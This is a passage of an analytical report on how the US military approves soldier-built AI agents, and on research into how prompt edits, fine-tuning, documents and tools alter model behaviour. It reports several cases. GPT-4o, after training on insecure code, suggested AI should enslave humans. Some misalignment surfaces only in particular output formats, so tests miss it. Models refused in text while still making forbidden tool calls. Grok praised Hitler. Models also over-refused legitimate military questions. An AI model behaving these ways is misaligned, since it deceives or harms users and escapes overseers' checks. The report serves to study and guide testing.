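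Even the official user counts for GenAI.mil don't quite agree. The platform passed one million users in little more than a month and had 1.2 million by late April. At the start of July, Kelley (2026), in *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*, reported a total of almost 1.7 million. James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary of defense, gave 1.7 million again on 22 September. That same week, Graham (2026), in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, reported a weekly count of more than 2 million from the Pentagon's top AI officer. A platform's weekly users cannot outnumber its total users, so Mazol may have been quoting the July count.

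Most of the agents probably matter very little. The April figures work out to about 11 uses per agent, and a popular agent may account for thousands of uses a week, so the typical agent must have run only a few times before somebody dropped the idea. Overseers have to find the few agents that many people rely on and the few obscure ones that inform an important decision.

### How a tool inherits its approval

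The U.S. Army set out its version of inherited approval in *Army Low-Code/No-Code Development Guidance* (2025), before GenAI.mil existed. Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer, signed the memo that July. It covers platforms on which people build applications from ready-made parts, with little or no programming.

An authorizing official first evaluates the platform's security risks and signs an authorization to operate. The same official certifies that every application inside the platform inherits its security controls and needs no certification or authorization of its own. A soldier can then open the platform and build a tool from its components. Basic access to Vantage, for example, requires a military identity card and a certificate in cyber awareness. The finished tool counts as authorized, although no reviewer has looked at it. Joyce (2026), writing from inside the Army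 in *Every Soldier a Software Builder*, confirms that such tools inherit approval automatically.

Inheriting the platform's approval makes sense for security. A separate authorization could take months or years, and inspecting the same login system again would mostly produce the same findings. But a tool can inherit only the protections that the platform enforces regardless of what the tool does. Vantage can stop any application from opening a file that its user has no right to see, but it cannot ensure that the application picks the right records, adds them up correctly or gives a commander the figure needed for a decision. Those depend on the soldier's design, which did not exist when the official signed the authorization.

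Garciga's memo never mentions AI. Its background section is about replacing business systems that perform "routine or common transactional functions". The first few users of a faulty leave-request form will probably notice the fault, but they may miss an error in a language model's summary, because it can read well and still be wrong.

Under the memo, each application has a sponsor, who handles requirements, funding and oversight, and an owner, who maintains the tool and manages access to its data. Neither has an explicit duty to test whether the tool's answers are right. The platform's owner has to look for vulnerabilities, try to break into the platform, and report every quarter on deployment speed, user adoption and the reduction in security incidents. A tool that was deployed quickly to thousands of soldiers but gave them wrong answers would improve the first two figures and leave the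 third unchanged.

The check was somewhat broader under earlier guidance. Executive Gov reported that each approved data platform needed a governance body to make sure users' tools stayed within the platform's approved scope as well as its security boundary. Garciga's 2025 memo also provides for governance forums but lets the chief information officer decide what they do.

Data gets more scrutiny than tools. The U.S. Army's *Army Data Modernization and Centralization to Vantage* (2025) requires a data steward to approve a data product for AI. The memo also required Army organisations to move their business and readiness data to Vantage by 31 March 2026. As they did so, a soldier with the right permissions could combine more and more separately approved records.

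Garciga's list of approved platforms includes Vantage but not Maven. For GenAI.mil, the Pentagon relies on an Impact Level 5 authorization, which Vincent describes as the highest level for sensitive unclassified data. *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) reports that ChatGPT's approval followed months of security testing. The official who spoke to Breaking Defense said the authorization shows compliance with "rigorous security controls" for handling information, which fairly describes its scope.

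In the same article, Robert Malpass, a deputy chief digital and AI officer, praised the Pentagon's testers for working on how to evaluate the safety and reliability of workflows that use AI. That is the right thing to evaluate, but his wording suggests that the testers were still developing their methods after users had built tens of thousands of agents.

### The January 2026 strategy

The pressure to build AI tools comes from senior leadership. The AI strategy of the Department of War (2026), which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued on 9 January, calls for "unleashing experimentation" with leading AI models throughout the department and includes GenAI.mil among its seven lead projects. Hegseth wants new commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release, so the model a soldier's agent runs on may change without the soldier doing anything. Nextgov's *Pentagon adds Google’s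 latest model to GenAI.mil as usage soars* (2026) reported the addition of a new model within weeks of Agent Designer's launch.

Hegseth's list of "blockers" to eliminate includes authorizations to operate and "test and evaluation and certification". A Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly can waive any requirement not set by law. An authorization may be redundant because another office has already done the work, but nobody else is likely to have tested a soldier's new tool, so it may go untested if the board waives that requirement.

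In the strategy's defence, Hegseth writes that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Andrew Mapes, then the acting principal deputy in the Pentagon's AI office, said at the conference where Malpass spoke that the military could no longer take five or ten years to bring in something new. The history of mission-planning computers supports his point, but it doesn't justify skipping tests, because F-16 crews received a tested version of FalconView just nine months after the contract.

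The strategy also calls for criteria for "robust experimentation" and for measures of both usage and mission impact, which will largely decide future funding. Usage is much easier to measure than mission impact. Glassman doubted that there would be "cold, hard metrics" for all the efficiency gains, but said a short-staffed team had used GenAI.mil to write a report for Congress and told him it was their best in five years. The team was judging its own work, and Glassman didn't name the report, so outsiders can't check the claim.

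He also described staff as "pressurized" to use the tools. That pressure weakens a safeguard in user innovation, since someone who builds an agent because a superior wants to see agents has less reason to notice if it doesn't work than someone who builds a tool for their own benefit.

### VECTOR, the promotion-board assistant

In early 2026, a message advertising a tool called VECTOR circulated in parts of the Army. DefenseScoop's *Meet VECTOR* found that a non-commissioned officer had built it on Army Vantage without official approval. The tool offered help with writing performance evaluations and preparing for promotion boards, the panels of senior leaders who decide which soldiers advance. According to the message, VECTOR used historical board data and scoring rubrics to show soldiers how they compared with their peers, protected personal information, and kept each user's session separate.

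Within days the Army suspended VECTOR for a "compliance review". Cynthia Smith, an Army spokesperson, denied that the tool had access to "historic, sensitive data". She did not say whether the rest of the advertisement was accurate or how far the tool had spread.

Carlton Haelig, who studies military innovation at the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, said that if VECTOR did have the historical data, he would first want to know how an unapproved program had obtained it. If it did not, he said, VECTOR was probably an experiment that was "not ready for prime time".

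If the Army's version is right, nobody got at the files, but soldiers who used the tool would have believed that its forecasts rested on the results of real boards when they rested on something else, perhaps only the published regulations. Access controls do not detect a false description of a tool. The builder could not easily have checked the forecasts either, because the obvious test is to compare them with what past boards decided, and on the Army's account VECTOR had no access to those decisions.

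Haelig thought the consequences were relatively low because the tool was administrative, and he saw the episode as a sign of "a healthy ecosystem". The consequences are low compared with combat, but promotion determines a soldier's pay and career. Task & Purpose reports that the Army also has an official program that uses algorithms to screen enlisted soldiers' files for eligibility and basic scores, and that the general in charge of its personnel command has explained why. A soldier who gets a bad result from that program at least knows whom to ask.

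Garciga later said that the Army had taken VECTOR offline only briefly. In DefenseScoop's *An 82nd Airborne unit built its own AI tools*, he calls the review "standard practice for newly developed capabilities". This seems inconsistent with his memo, under which a new application does not need its own certification. The order of events also suggests that the advertisement prompted the review, and that a less publicized tool might not have been reviewed.

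### The 82nd Airborne's readiness tools

Garciga compared VECTOR with tools that the Army presents as an example to follow. Since October 2025, an intelligence battalion of the 82nd Airborne Division has used these tools to combine its personnel, equipment and property records. The division must be able to deploy anywhere in the world within 18 hours, and the tools give commanders a "live snapshot" of how ready the battalion is. Warrant Officer Charles Davis, the battalion's chief maintenance officer, explained that he built the tools because no one told him he couldn't. He used Maven, a system he had never used before 2025.

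This is user innovation much as von Hippel describes it. Davis knew which records mattered and what was wrong with the old way of collecting them. Major Brandon Smith, the battalion's executive officer, said the tools had reduced monotonous staff work and helped commanders decide faster. Neither man cited a measured error rate, so the evidence for the tools is that their users like them.

Totals are easier to check than VECTOR's forecasts. If the display shows forty working trucks, a lieutenant can walk to the motor pool and count them. Checking becomes harder as the tools spread to brigade level, which they had begun to do by February 2026. Brigade staff work further from the trucks and may not know which battalions update their records every day and which update them only on Fridays. They will also be tempted to compare battalions, although Davis built the tools to solve his own battalion's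 problems.

A central task force has since begun streamlining workflows for the 82nd Airborne and the corps above it, according to Collins (2026) in *All About GenAI.mil Task Force, the Team Accelerating Pentagon’s AI Transformation*. The task force could become the sort of permanent owner that kept FalconView going, but its assignment is to speed up adoption, which is a different job from checking whether a popular tool is right.

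### The safe playground

Garciga compares the Army's approach to a playground with soft ground, no sharp edges, a fence and some cameras, where soldiers can "go wild". He considers their experiments safe as long as the Army can keep its data from leaking or reaching hostile countries. He says technical guardrails usually catch people who try something they shouldn't, such as intelligence work on a platform that isn't ready for it. In those cases, he says, the remedy is mostly training.

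The best argument for the playground is that soldiers would use AI without it. A first sergeant told DefenseScoop that it would be naive to think soldiers were not already using AI to write evaluations. *AI on the Frontline* (Kreps, 2025) warns about "shadow" adoption, in which units take up commercial tools that nobody has vetted. Its example is Ukrainian soldiers who coordinated operations over Telegram because it was convenient, until their government banned it from official devices in 2024 for fear that Russia could exploit it. Kreps's remedy includes secure, approved tools for common tasks, which is close to what Garciga is offering. An approved platform can at least log what soldiers build, whereas the Army may never find out if a soldier pastes the same records into a public chatbot on a private phone.

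Haelig doesn't want to close the playground either. He fears that in the rush to adopt AI, tools miss the procedures and reviews they would otherwise get, and that this will matter far more for tools used in combat than for those used in paperwork. Justin Lynch of the Atlantic Council, another think tank, sees benefits in a tool like VECTOR, which could reduce bias by helping superiors who write poorly. He would want to know that it opened no back door into other Army systems and exposed no personal information. He also wants validation and verification, to test whether the tool does what the Army intends. He would add enough safeguards to make such work safe, "but no more".

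The disagreement is about what "safe" means. Garciga mostly means that the data are secure, and platform limits are well suited to protecting data. Those limits can address Lynch's first two concerns but not validation. Garciga's remark that the guardrails "usually" catch misuse is hard to assess, because he gave no figures and his office can count only the cases it catches.

| Risk | What platform limits can do | Example |
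|---|---|---|
| An outsider gets in, or data leak out | Prevent or detect many cases, through logins, network controls and logs | An adversary copies a battalion's readiness display |
| A user opens forbidden records | Block it, if the permissions are correct | A promotion tool reads past board results |
| Permitted records become sensitive in combination | Catch little, if permissions cover each source separately | Personnel and equipment records together reveal that a unit cannot deploy |
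| Someone uses a platform for the wrong kind of work | Catch it if the data or connections give it away | Intelligence analysis on an administrative platform |
| A tool gives wrong answers from permitted data | Very little | A promotion forecast with no board results behind it |
| People use a correct answer for the wrong decision | Almost nothing | A brigade ranks battalions that keep their records differently |

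The last two risks grow as soldiers take on harder jobs. Entries in a U.S. Army competition for AI workflows on Vantage included legal assistance for commanders handling disciplinary cases, where a plausible error could harm the accused. *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026) describes an Army task force that has planned an entire cyber protection team of AI agents. A task force of specialists may well test its agents more thoroughly than a lone sergeant would, but inherited approval does not require this, so the testing would depend on its members knowing they should do it.

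The Army could not review every tool by hand. Reviewing the 103,000 agents of April 2026 at one hour each would have taken one person about fifty working years, most of that time on agents their makers had already abandoned. Platform owners already have to track usage, so they could identify the tools that spread, and Joyce proposes a formal review for those. This method would have caught a tool as popular as FalconView, but it would miss one that a single commander consults once, before deciding which battalion to send.

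## How a user's change alters the behaviour that was tested

Inherited approval assumes that a tool built on a tested model will behave much as the model did in its tests. Researchers have checked this by changing one thing about a language model and repeating the test. Most count how often the model answers harmful requests that its developers trained it to refuse, since refusals are fairly easy to count. The experiments still matter to a battalion concerned with accurate summaries rather than refusals, because they show how often a change aimed at one behaviour unintentionally alters another.

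### Edited instructions: Grok in May and July 2025

Grok is a chatbot from xAI that replies to posts on the social network X. In 2025, faulty edits to its system prompt, the standing instructions a model is given, twice changed what it posted in public. xAI is a supplier, not an operator, but anyone who builds an agent on GenAI.mil writes the same kind of instructions.

On 14 May 2025, Grok began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to questions about baseball, animals and taxes (Czopek, 2025, *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*). xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" of the prompt. In a statement quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025), the company said someone had bypassed its review process for such edits.

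The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) reports that xAI restored the old prompt and promised to publish its prompts, stop employees from editing them without review, and have a team watch Grok's output around the clock. Grok's answers had also cast doubt on the number of Jews murdered in the Holocaust. The Decoder suggests that this was a side effect, because the edit reportedly included a general instruction to distrust mainstream accounts. The reported wording comes from Grok's own output, which is poor evidence, but if it is accurate, an edit meant for one political topic changed the answers on another.

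A worse incident began late on 7 July, when an update to other software added a block of retired instructions to the ones Grok was receiving. The next day Grok praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler", and xAI switched it off on X about sixteen hours after the update. xAI said in a statement, which survives in an unofficial copy titled *groks instructies*, that it normally tests the language model first and then the whole chatbot, with its prompt and tools, against the range of people who use X. The retired instructions evidently bypassed those tests or passed them unnoticed.

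xAI's engineers tested different versions of the instructions to find the cause, and they blamed three lines. One encouraged Grok to offend the "politically correct", and a careful reviewer might have stopped it. The other two, which sound harmless, asked Grok to reflect the tone and context of a post and to reply like a human. By xAI's account, these two lines led Grok to match the posts already in the thread, including hateful ones.

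Outsiders cannot repeat xAI's experiments, and another change could explain Grok's behaviour. Czopek notes that over the preceding holiday weekend, the company had also changed its published prompt so that Grok would not avoid politically incorrect claims. Both explanations involve a few sentences of instructions and no retraining. xAI deleted the retired text, replayed the posts that had triggered the behaviour, and added monitoring and pre-release checks. The May remedies had addressed who could edit the prompt, but the text that caused the problem in July came from elsewhere in the software. A published prompt shows what the company approved, which may differ from what the model receives.

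Most edits to a model's instructions have little effect, but some sharply reduce its accuracy. *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (2026) tested ten versions of the instructions for each of two small models, changing only the spacing. The net change on 240 test questions was never more than about four percentage points. The paper also tested ten false rules. Neither model followed the rules that contradicted plain facts, such as one that treated a week as six days. But a rule to round arithmetic answers to the nearest ten cut one model's accuracy in arithmetic from 90 to 10 per cent and the other's from 57 to 13. Someone reading the ten rules beforehand would have struggled to predict which one would work.

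*The System Prompt Illusion* (2026) offers a partial explanation, based on measurements of internal processing in 17 models. Instructions about a persona or an output format changed this processing deeply, while instructions to be safe barely changed it. Deeper internal changes tended to accompany larger changes in behaviour (a correlation of 0.76). A clerk who asks for a different report format may therefore change the system's behaviour more than they expect, while adding a warning to be careful may have less effect than they hope.

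### Retraining on harmless data

A unit can fine-tune a model to handle the unit's records better by training it further on examples of the work. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) tested how fine-tuning affects a model's safeguards. They fine-tuned two models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat, on public collections of ordinary instructions and helpful answers. They then gave the models 330 harmful requests in eleven prohibited categories and had GPT-4 score each answer from 1 to 5. Their harmfulness rate is the share of answers that scored 5.

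After one pass of fine-tuning on the Alpaca dataset, the rate of harmful responses rose from 5.5 to 31.8 per cent for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3 to 16.1 per cent for Llama. The Dolly dataset had a somewhat smaller effect on both. Neither dataset was meant to teach harmful behaviour. The fine-tuned models remained good at ordinary tasks, so a unit that checked only the work it had trained for would have missed the increase in harmful responses.

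Later experiments found less uniform effects. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier researchers chose their training settings almost arbitrarily. They instead chose settings for accuracy on a specific task, as a practitioner would. They fine-tuned four small models on harmless data and tested them on 1,840 harmful requests. Safety generally fell during the first two passes through the data and then recovered. By the end, one model was less safe than before, two were about as safe as before, and the fourth, which had started with poor safety, had improved.

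Medical models show a similar spread. In *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026), medical fine-tuning made one family of models safer and three less safe, while in a fifth family the effect depended on the model's size. *Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models* (Paramkusham, 2026) reports 216 runs with three small models in health care, law and finance. Among the models with safety training, compliance with harmful requests rose by 3 points on average, but by 10 for one model in health care. On a test of truthfulness, the same model lost 6 to 7 points in health care and finance, while another gained about 2 in law and finance.

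Paramkusham also traced an apparent collapse in one model's safeguards to a scoring error. The scoring program recognised refusals by phrases such as "I'm sorry, but", and it missed them when the model used a curly apostrophe instead of a straight one, which inflated the model's failure rate several times over. An operator who tests a modified system with a home-made script could easily make the same mistake.

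Fine-tuned models can apparently still recognise a harmful request. *DataShield* (2026) describes measurements of models' internal states before and after harmless fine-tuning. The states for harmful and harmless requests remained clearly separate, but the models became more ready to comply with harmful requests.

*Lost in Refusal* (2026) compares a fine-tuned model with two copies that were given random changes of the same size. Fine-tuning raised the measured rate of unsafe answers by 14.1 points, while the random changes raised it by 0.3 points in one copy and lowered it by 0.3 in the other, so random damage does not explain the increase. Another fine-tuning run made a model clearly better at its task of summarising articles, but also raised the rate in Korean by 4.5 points. A tester therefore cannot judge the loss of safety from how much the model has changed or how well it does its new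 job. These comparisons were exploratory, and the paper reports doubts about the reliability of the automated judge that produced its safety scores.

Defences have had uneven results. Qi and colleagues mixed examples of proper refusals into the Alpaca data, which lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate from 31.8 per cent to about 20, still well above the original 5.5. Increasing the number of examples from 500 to 1,000 brought no further improvement. *SafeGene* (2026) presents a correction that developers apply after fine-tuning. Across five model families, it cut the average success rate of harmful requests from about 40 to 28 per cent without reducing accuracy. But when Paramkusham mixed safety examples into the training data, compliance with harmful requests rose by almost 10 points on average.

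Some users want fewer refusals, because models often turn down legitimate military questions that mention weapons or violence. FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues (2026) report in *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* that modifying a military model to refuse less raised its answer rate by 66.5 points and lowered its performance on other military tasks by about 2 per cent. A regression test of those other tasks would have shown little sign of the change.

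### Narrow training with broad effects

Training a model on faulty data in one area can also change its behaviour in others. In work first released in 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 synthetic programming tasks whose solutions contained security flaws. The model then gave disturbing answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as suggesting that AI should enslave humans. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a notice of the paper's publication in *Nature*, gives the rate as about 20 per cent, against zero for the original model. Betley's team named the effect "emergent misalignment".

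The 20 per cent comes from eight questions that the team picked because they produced interesting behaviour. On 48 questions the team had fixed in advance, the rate was 6 per cent, as Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*. They repeated the experiment with GPT-4o and twelve open models, training each on insecure code and, for comparison, on secure code. They then had the models complete 240 neutral sentences, such as one beginning "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". After training on secure code, one model wrote that it would end the friendship, but after training on insecure code it described a confrontation at gunpoint.

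GPT-4o again showed the effect, but only two of the twelve open models showed it in both training runs. Those two were among the largest, with more than 200 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Most of the fine-tuning experiments use small models, so they may be a poor guide to what happens when somebody retrains a large one.

The misalignment also came late in training. The models that became misaligned had, on average, learned 93 per cent of the coding task by the last point at which they still behaved normally. Schreiber and Goldstein conclude that developers can avoid the problem by stopping training early. They could not inspect intermediate versions of GPT-4o, but a much lower learning rate removed about three-quarters of its misalignment and kept almost all of the skill. Stopping early is practical only for someone who saves copies of the model during training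 and has a test for misalignment, and a unit adapting a model to its own records may have neither.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes the same effect from training on wrong advice about health, law, personal finance and car maintenance as from training on insecure code. Subtly wrong advice did slightly more damage than obviously wrong advice. The finding is relevant to a battalion that trains a model on old repair records, although those records would have to be very bad to match the experiment, in which every answer was deliberately wrong.

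Researchers don't fully understand why the effect spreads. One interpretation is that the model learns a general persona from narrow examples of bad behaviour. The effect also spreads unevenly. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that a model's internal state before the training partly predicted which questions would later draw misaligned answers. This may one day give testers a warning, but it is still far from a forecast of where the effect will appear.

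Tests after retraining may miss misalignment that appears only in certain contexts. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) mixed good conversations into the insecure code used for training, a remedy that other researchers had proposed. GPT-4o then gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4 per cent of the standard questions, even when nine-tenths of the training data was insecure code. But when the researchers asked for answers in a format that resembled code, the rate was 22 per cent for a model trained on data that was only one-fifth insecure code. Another model, trained on recipes in which only the fish dishes were dangerous, behaved well on general questions but sometimes gave misaligned answers to questions about fishing.

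One person could therefore introduce a fault by retraining a model and miss it despite thorough testing. Months later, someone else could trigger the fault by changing the output format. Neither person would have any reason to connect the two changes.

### Documents the model reads

Many organisations prefer to give a model documents to consult, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. This leaves the model itself unchanged and reduces the number of facts it invents, but it can also weaken safeguards. In *RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (2025), Llama-3-8B gave unsafe answers to 0.3 per cent of test questions on its own and to 7.9 per cent when it also received documents that the researchers had classified as safe. Harmful documents raised the rate further, but 82 per cent of the unsafe answers came with safe documents, so screening out harmful ones would not have prevented most of them.

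It is unclear why safe documents should have this effect. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026) discusses a hypothesis that harmless text can prompt a model to recall unsafe information from its original training. It also criticises earlier experiments for not controlling what the documents contained, and compares four conditions: no documents, random documents, documents on the topic and documents that contain the exact answer. The 2025 figures show that adding documents can change a model's behaviour, but an operator cannot use them to identify which folders are likely to cause problems.

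Bad examples in a prompt can cause broad misalignment without any retraining. Schreiber and Goldstein cite an experiment by Afonin and colleagues in which examples of bad medical and security advice did so at rates of 2 to 17 per cent, but examples of insecure code had no such effect.

The contents of a live source also change after the test. Willison (2025) quotes xAI's explanation of a fault in Grok 4, the successor to the model in the July incident. When asked for its surname, the model had none, so it searched the web, found the "MechaHitler" joke and based its answer on that. xAI adjusted the prompt again. Stored memory (notes an agent keeps from earlier sessions) reaches a model in much the same way as a retrieved document, so there is reason to expect similar effects, though this is an inference rather than a measurement.

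### Tools

Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, tested whether a model that refuses a request in text also refrains from carrying it out with tools. They gave six leading models simulated tools, such as a database of patient records, and asked for things that the rules of six regulated fields forbid. Sometimes a model declined the request in its written reply but still called the forbidden tool. All six models did this, and it happened 219 times even when the prompt included extra safety instructions. A tester who read only the replies would have counted those runs as safe.

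The wording of the prompt had a large effect on how often models made forbidden tool calls. Cartagena and Teixeira tested a neutral prompt, one that urged caution and one that encouraged the model to call tools freely. Across the three, the share of runs without a forbidden call varied by 21 percentage points for the steadiest model and by 57 for the most sensitive. Many of the requests were deliberate attempts to trick the model, so ordinary users would see fewer forbidden calls. Still, an operator might well add a line about using every available tool to get fuller answers, which would be a trivial change in an assistant that can only write but a serious one in an assistant that can export records.

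The result appears to conflict with *The System Prompt Illusion*, which found that safety instructions had little effect. Cartagena and Teixeira made three comparisons for each of six models, and 16 of the 18 showed a significant difference, so at least four of the models must have behaved differently with the cautious prompt than with the neutral one. Both papers may be right, because they cover different models and different behaviour, but it isn't safe to assume that a safety instruction is useless or that it is enough.

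Cartagena and Teixeira also tried software that checks each tool call against fixed rules and blocks the forbidden ones. The models attempted forbidden calls just as often, but they leaked less personal information in every case. The block does not depend on how the model behaves, so it should keep working after a user rewrites the prompt or replaces the model, as long as the rules cover any tools the user has added.

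### Parts that work separately and fail together

A test of one component relies on assumptions about what the other components will send it. Vishnubhotla and colleagues ran into this with their safety judge, Llama Guard, a model that Meta trained to detect harmful answers. After training on multiple-choice questions, some of their models began to answer everything, including harmful requests, with a single letter or word. Llama Guard classified many of these meaningless replies as unsafe, probably because its training data contained nothing like them. The judge was reasonable on ordinary prose and the models had learned their task, so the false alarms came from combining the two.

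Smaller mismatches can have a similar effect. *Shortcut Sensitivity in Agent-Safety Evaluations* (2026) tested Claude Haiku 4.5 as a guard that approved or blocked 64 steps of an agent's work, half of them safe. Renaming the tools increased the share of safe steps it blocked by 23 percentage points, although the sample was small and the true increase could plausibly be anywhere from 6 to 39 points. Changing only the formatting had no clear effect. The model still blocked every unsafe step in all of these tests, which is the protection that matters most, but the extra false alarms may tempt operators to switch the guard off.

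A filter that inspects tool calls one at a time will miss harm that arises only from their combination. Cartagena and Teixeira cite an experiment by Li and colleagues in which individually harmless tool calls combined into harmful sequences in more than 90 per cent of attempts.

Two models may also have the same weakness. Suppose one model makes an error in 5 per cent of its summaries, and a second model, which checks them, missed a tenth of the errors in its own test. If their mistakes are unrelated, 0.5 per cent of the summaries will contain an error that the second model misses. If both are versions of the same model and misread the same abbreviations, the figure could approach 5 per cent. The separate test results would be the same in both cases, so only testing the models together would reveal the difference.

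Testing every pair of agents soon becomes laborious. A team of *n* agents has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so a team of ten has 45, not counting groups of three or the different orders in which the agents could work. In the experiments with Llama Guard and Claude Haiku 4.5, a single guard judged a single model's output or steps, so the results don't show how often larger teams fail.

### Which effects a tester can predict

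Before accepting a change, a tester wants to know which way it will shift the system's behaviour, how far, and whether an ordinary test would detect the shift. The table lists changes by how predictable their effects are, starting with the most predictable.

| Change | What a tester can predict | Where the evidence is weak |
|---|---|---|
| Spacing of the instructions | A shift of a few points at most | Two small models |
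| New tool | The worst it could do, from its permissions, but not how often the model will misuse it | Simulated tools, and many requests designed to trick the model |
| New documents | Fewer invented facts and possibly weaker safeguards, by an unknown amount | Few models, little control over what the documents contained, and only analogy for stored memory |
| New wording of the instructions | Often the intended effect, seldom the side effects | The Grok cases rest largely on xAI's own account |
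| Retraining | Neither the direction nor the size, and some faults appear only in particular contexts | Mostly small models, with conflicting results for defences |
| Combination with other models or agents | Very little before a test of the whole | A few pairs of components, and mostly reasoning for larger teams |

A new purpose has no row, because it leaves the system's behaviour as it was.

The evidence is strongest for ranking retraining low in predictability, because several teams made comparable changes and saw safety fall, hold steady or improve. The order of tools, documents and wording is partly a judgement, because none of these experiments made all three changes to one model and scored them with the same test. Combinations rank last mainly because there is so much to test, though some are easy to predict, such as a model with a fixed block on certain tool calls. The whole ranking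 also relies on tests of refusal. If researchers instead measured wrong totals in a readiness report, new documents might well prove less predictable than retraining.

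## How military testers treat a system that has changed

Testers can seldom predict what a change will do to an AI system, so they have to test it again, and someone has to decide how much of the original testing to repeat. The American military has long done this with aircraft, missiles and radars, which their makers keep improving for decades. Its procedure assumes that a known official decides on each change and that engineers carry it out, so it works much less well when a sergeant makes the change alone in an afternoon.

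### From a change to a retest

A system that the Department of Defense buys through its normal process has a programme manager, the official who answers for its cost, schedule and performance. Department of Defense Manual 5000.101, *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), requires the manager of a system that uses AI to draw up criteria that will trigger new operational testing after fielding. The manager chooses the criteria, which for software that recognises vehicles in drone video might include a new camera, a retrained model and a move from desert to forest.

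The manager also controls the configuration, so that nobody can alter the fielded version without a recorded decision. For AI, the record has to cover more than program code, because a company can retrain a model without changing the software around it. Test plans under the manual must state how often the developers train each model and track changes by giving data and models version numbers. Testers also need to see the training data, the trained model and the developer's own version records. Under the manual, they are to help the manager write that access into the contract. This is sensible, because a company that has already been paid has little reason to hand over anything extra.

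A test strategy sets out what testers will measure and when. It has to name the measures they will repeat as the system evolves, and it includes a plan for spotting changes in the system's design or surroundings. Each model also needs a "model card", a short document that records its intended uses, limitations and performance under various conditions. A later tester can use the card to work out which results a change might have affected.

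Deciding how much to retest is harder. The manual ties the amount of testing to risk, meaning roughly how likely a fault is and how badly it would hurt the mission, but it gives no formula for a particular change. With ordinary machines, testers know a good deal about which parts affect each other, so they don't need to test a truck's brakes after mechanics replace its radio. According to the manual, AI models commonly depend on the rest of the system in ways that are hard to predict. A test team must then either repeat many tests that will probably find nothing or accept a risk that it can't estimate well.

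Under the manual, testers automate as many regression tests as they can. They also keep one set of test data hidden from the developers, who could otherwise tune the model to it, and they enlarge that set over time. Enlarging it is particularly useful for a system that changes often, because developers learn a little about the hidden data each time they see a score and adjust the model.

The manual also mentions differential testing, in which testers give similar versions of a system the same inputs and treat any disagreement as a possible fault. This suits a changed system because testers can compare it with the old version and don't need to know the right answers in advance. It is less useful for language models because they can word an answer differently each time, so testers first have to decide which differences matter.

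A change that affects how a unit fights may call for another round of operational testing, known as follow-on testing, because software tests alone cannot show whether users still know when to distrust the system. The American Patriot air defence system had been tested for decades when, in 2003, its batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq, killing three aircrew. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) recounts a later finding by a Pentagon advisory board that when the Patriot's built-in assumptions stopped holding, its operators had no way to question the sensor data.

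If a changed system misbehaves after all this, its operators need to be able to return to an earlier version or switch to a safer mode, and the manual tells test organisations to support ways of doing so. A programme that keeps its own copies of a model can easily return to an earlier version, but a unit that uses a commercial model on the supplier's computers can do so only while the supplier keeps that version running.

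### Autonomous weapons under Directive 3000.09

The military's strictest rules on changed systems apply to weapons. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, covers autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets by themselves once activated. It also covers semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected.

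The directive requires any change made after a weapon's initial operational testing to be tested enough to ensure that it has not weakened critical safety features. This is in effect a regression test, though the directive does not use that term. The test is narrow, because a weapon could keep every safety feature, such as the ability to break off an attack, and still become less accurate.

Testers must also look for new operating states. An operating state describes what the system is doing at a given moment. A hypothetical sentry gun might have four: watching, tracking, awaiting permission and firing. Its engineers draw up a table showing which states can follow which, known in the directive as a state transition matrix. Four states allow twelve moves from one to another, and the engineers will permit only some of them.

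If an update lets the gun keep tracking after it loses radio contact, testers have a fifth state to study, and the number of possible moves between states rises to twenty. An update that lets the gun go straight from tracking to firing adds no state and changes only one entry in the table, but it takes the person out of the decision to fire. Under the directive, a change to the table may therefore require a new operational test of the whole system.

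This method works only if engineers can list all of the system's possible states. They can do this for a sentry gun, but not for an AI agent built on a language model, because its next action may depend on any of the text in its input.

Some changes also require a new review by senior Pentagon officials. Two under secretaries of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. They must review a weapon again if its algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change so much that it falls outside what they approved. The directive therefore applies the same test to a new use of an unaltered weapon as it does to new software.

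The directive also requires commanders to use these weapons in ways consistent with their design, testing and approval. Some weapons are exempt from the senior review, including supervised guns that defend a base by shooting down incoming missiles. A commander who wants to modify such a gun to attack people needs specific approval first. In an urgent case, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review, but the waiver does not cover the directive's testing rules.

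The directive applies only to weapons, so it does not cover the battalion's maintenance assistant, even after a staff officer has used the assistant to rank companies for a mission. That scope may change. On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed a memorandum ordering the Pentagon to rewrite the directive, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The January 2023 text was still current on 24 July, when Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* described the update as pending.

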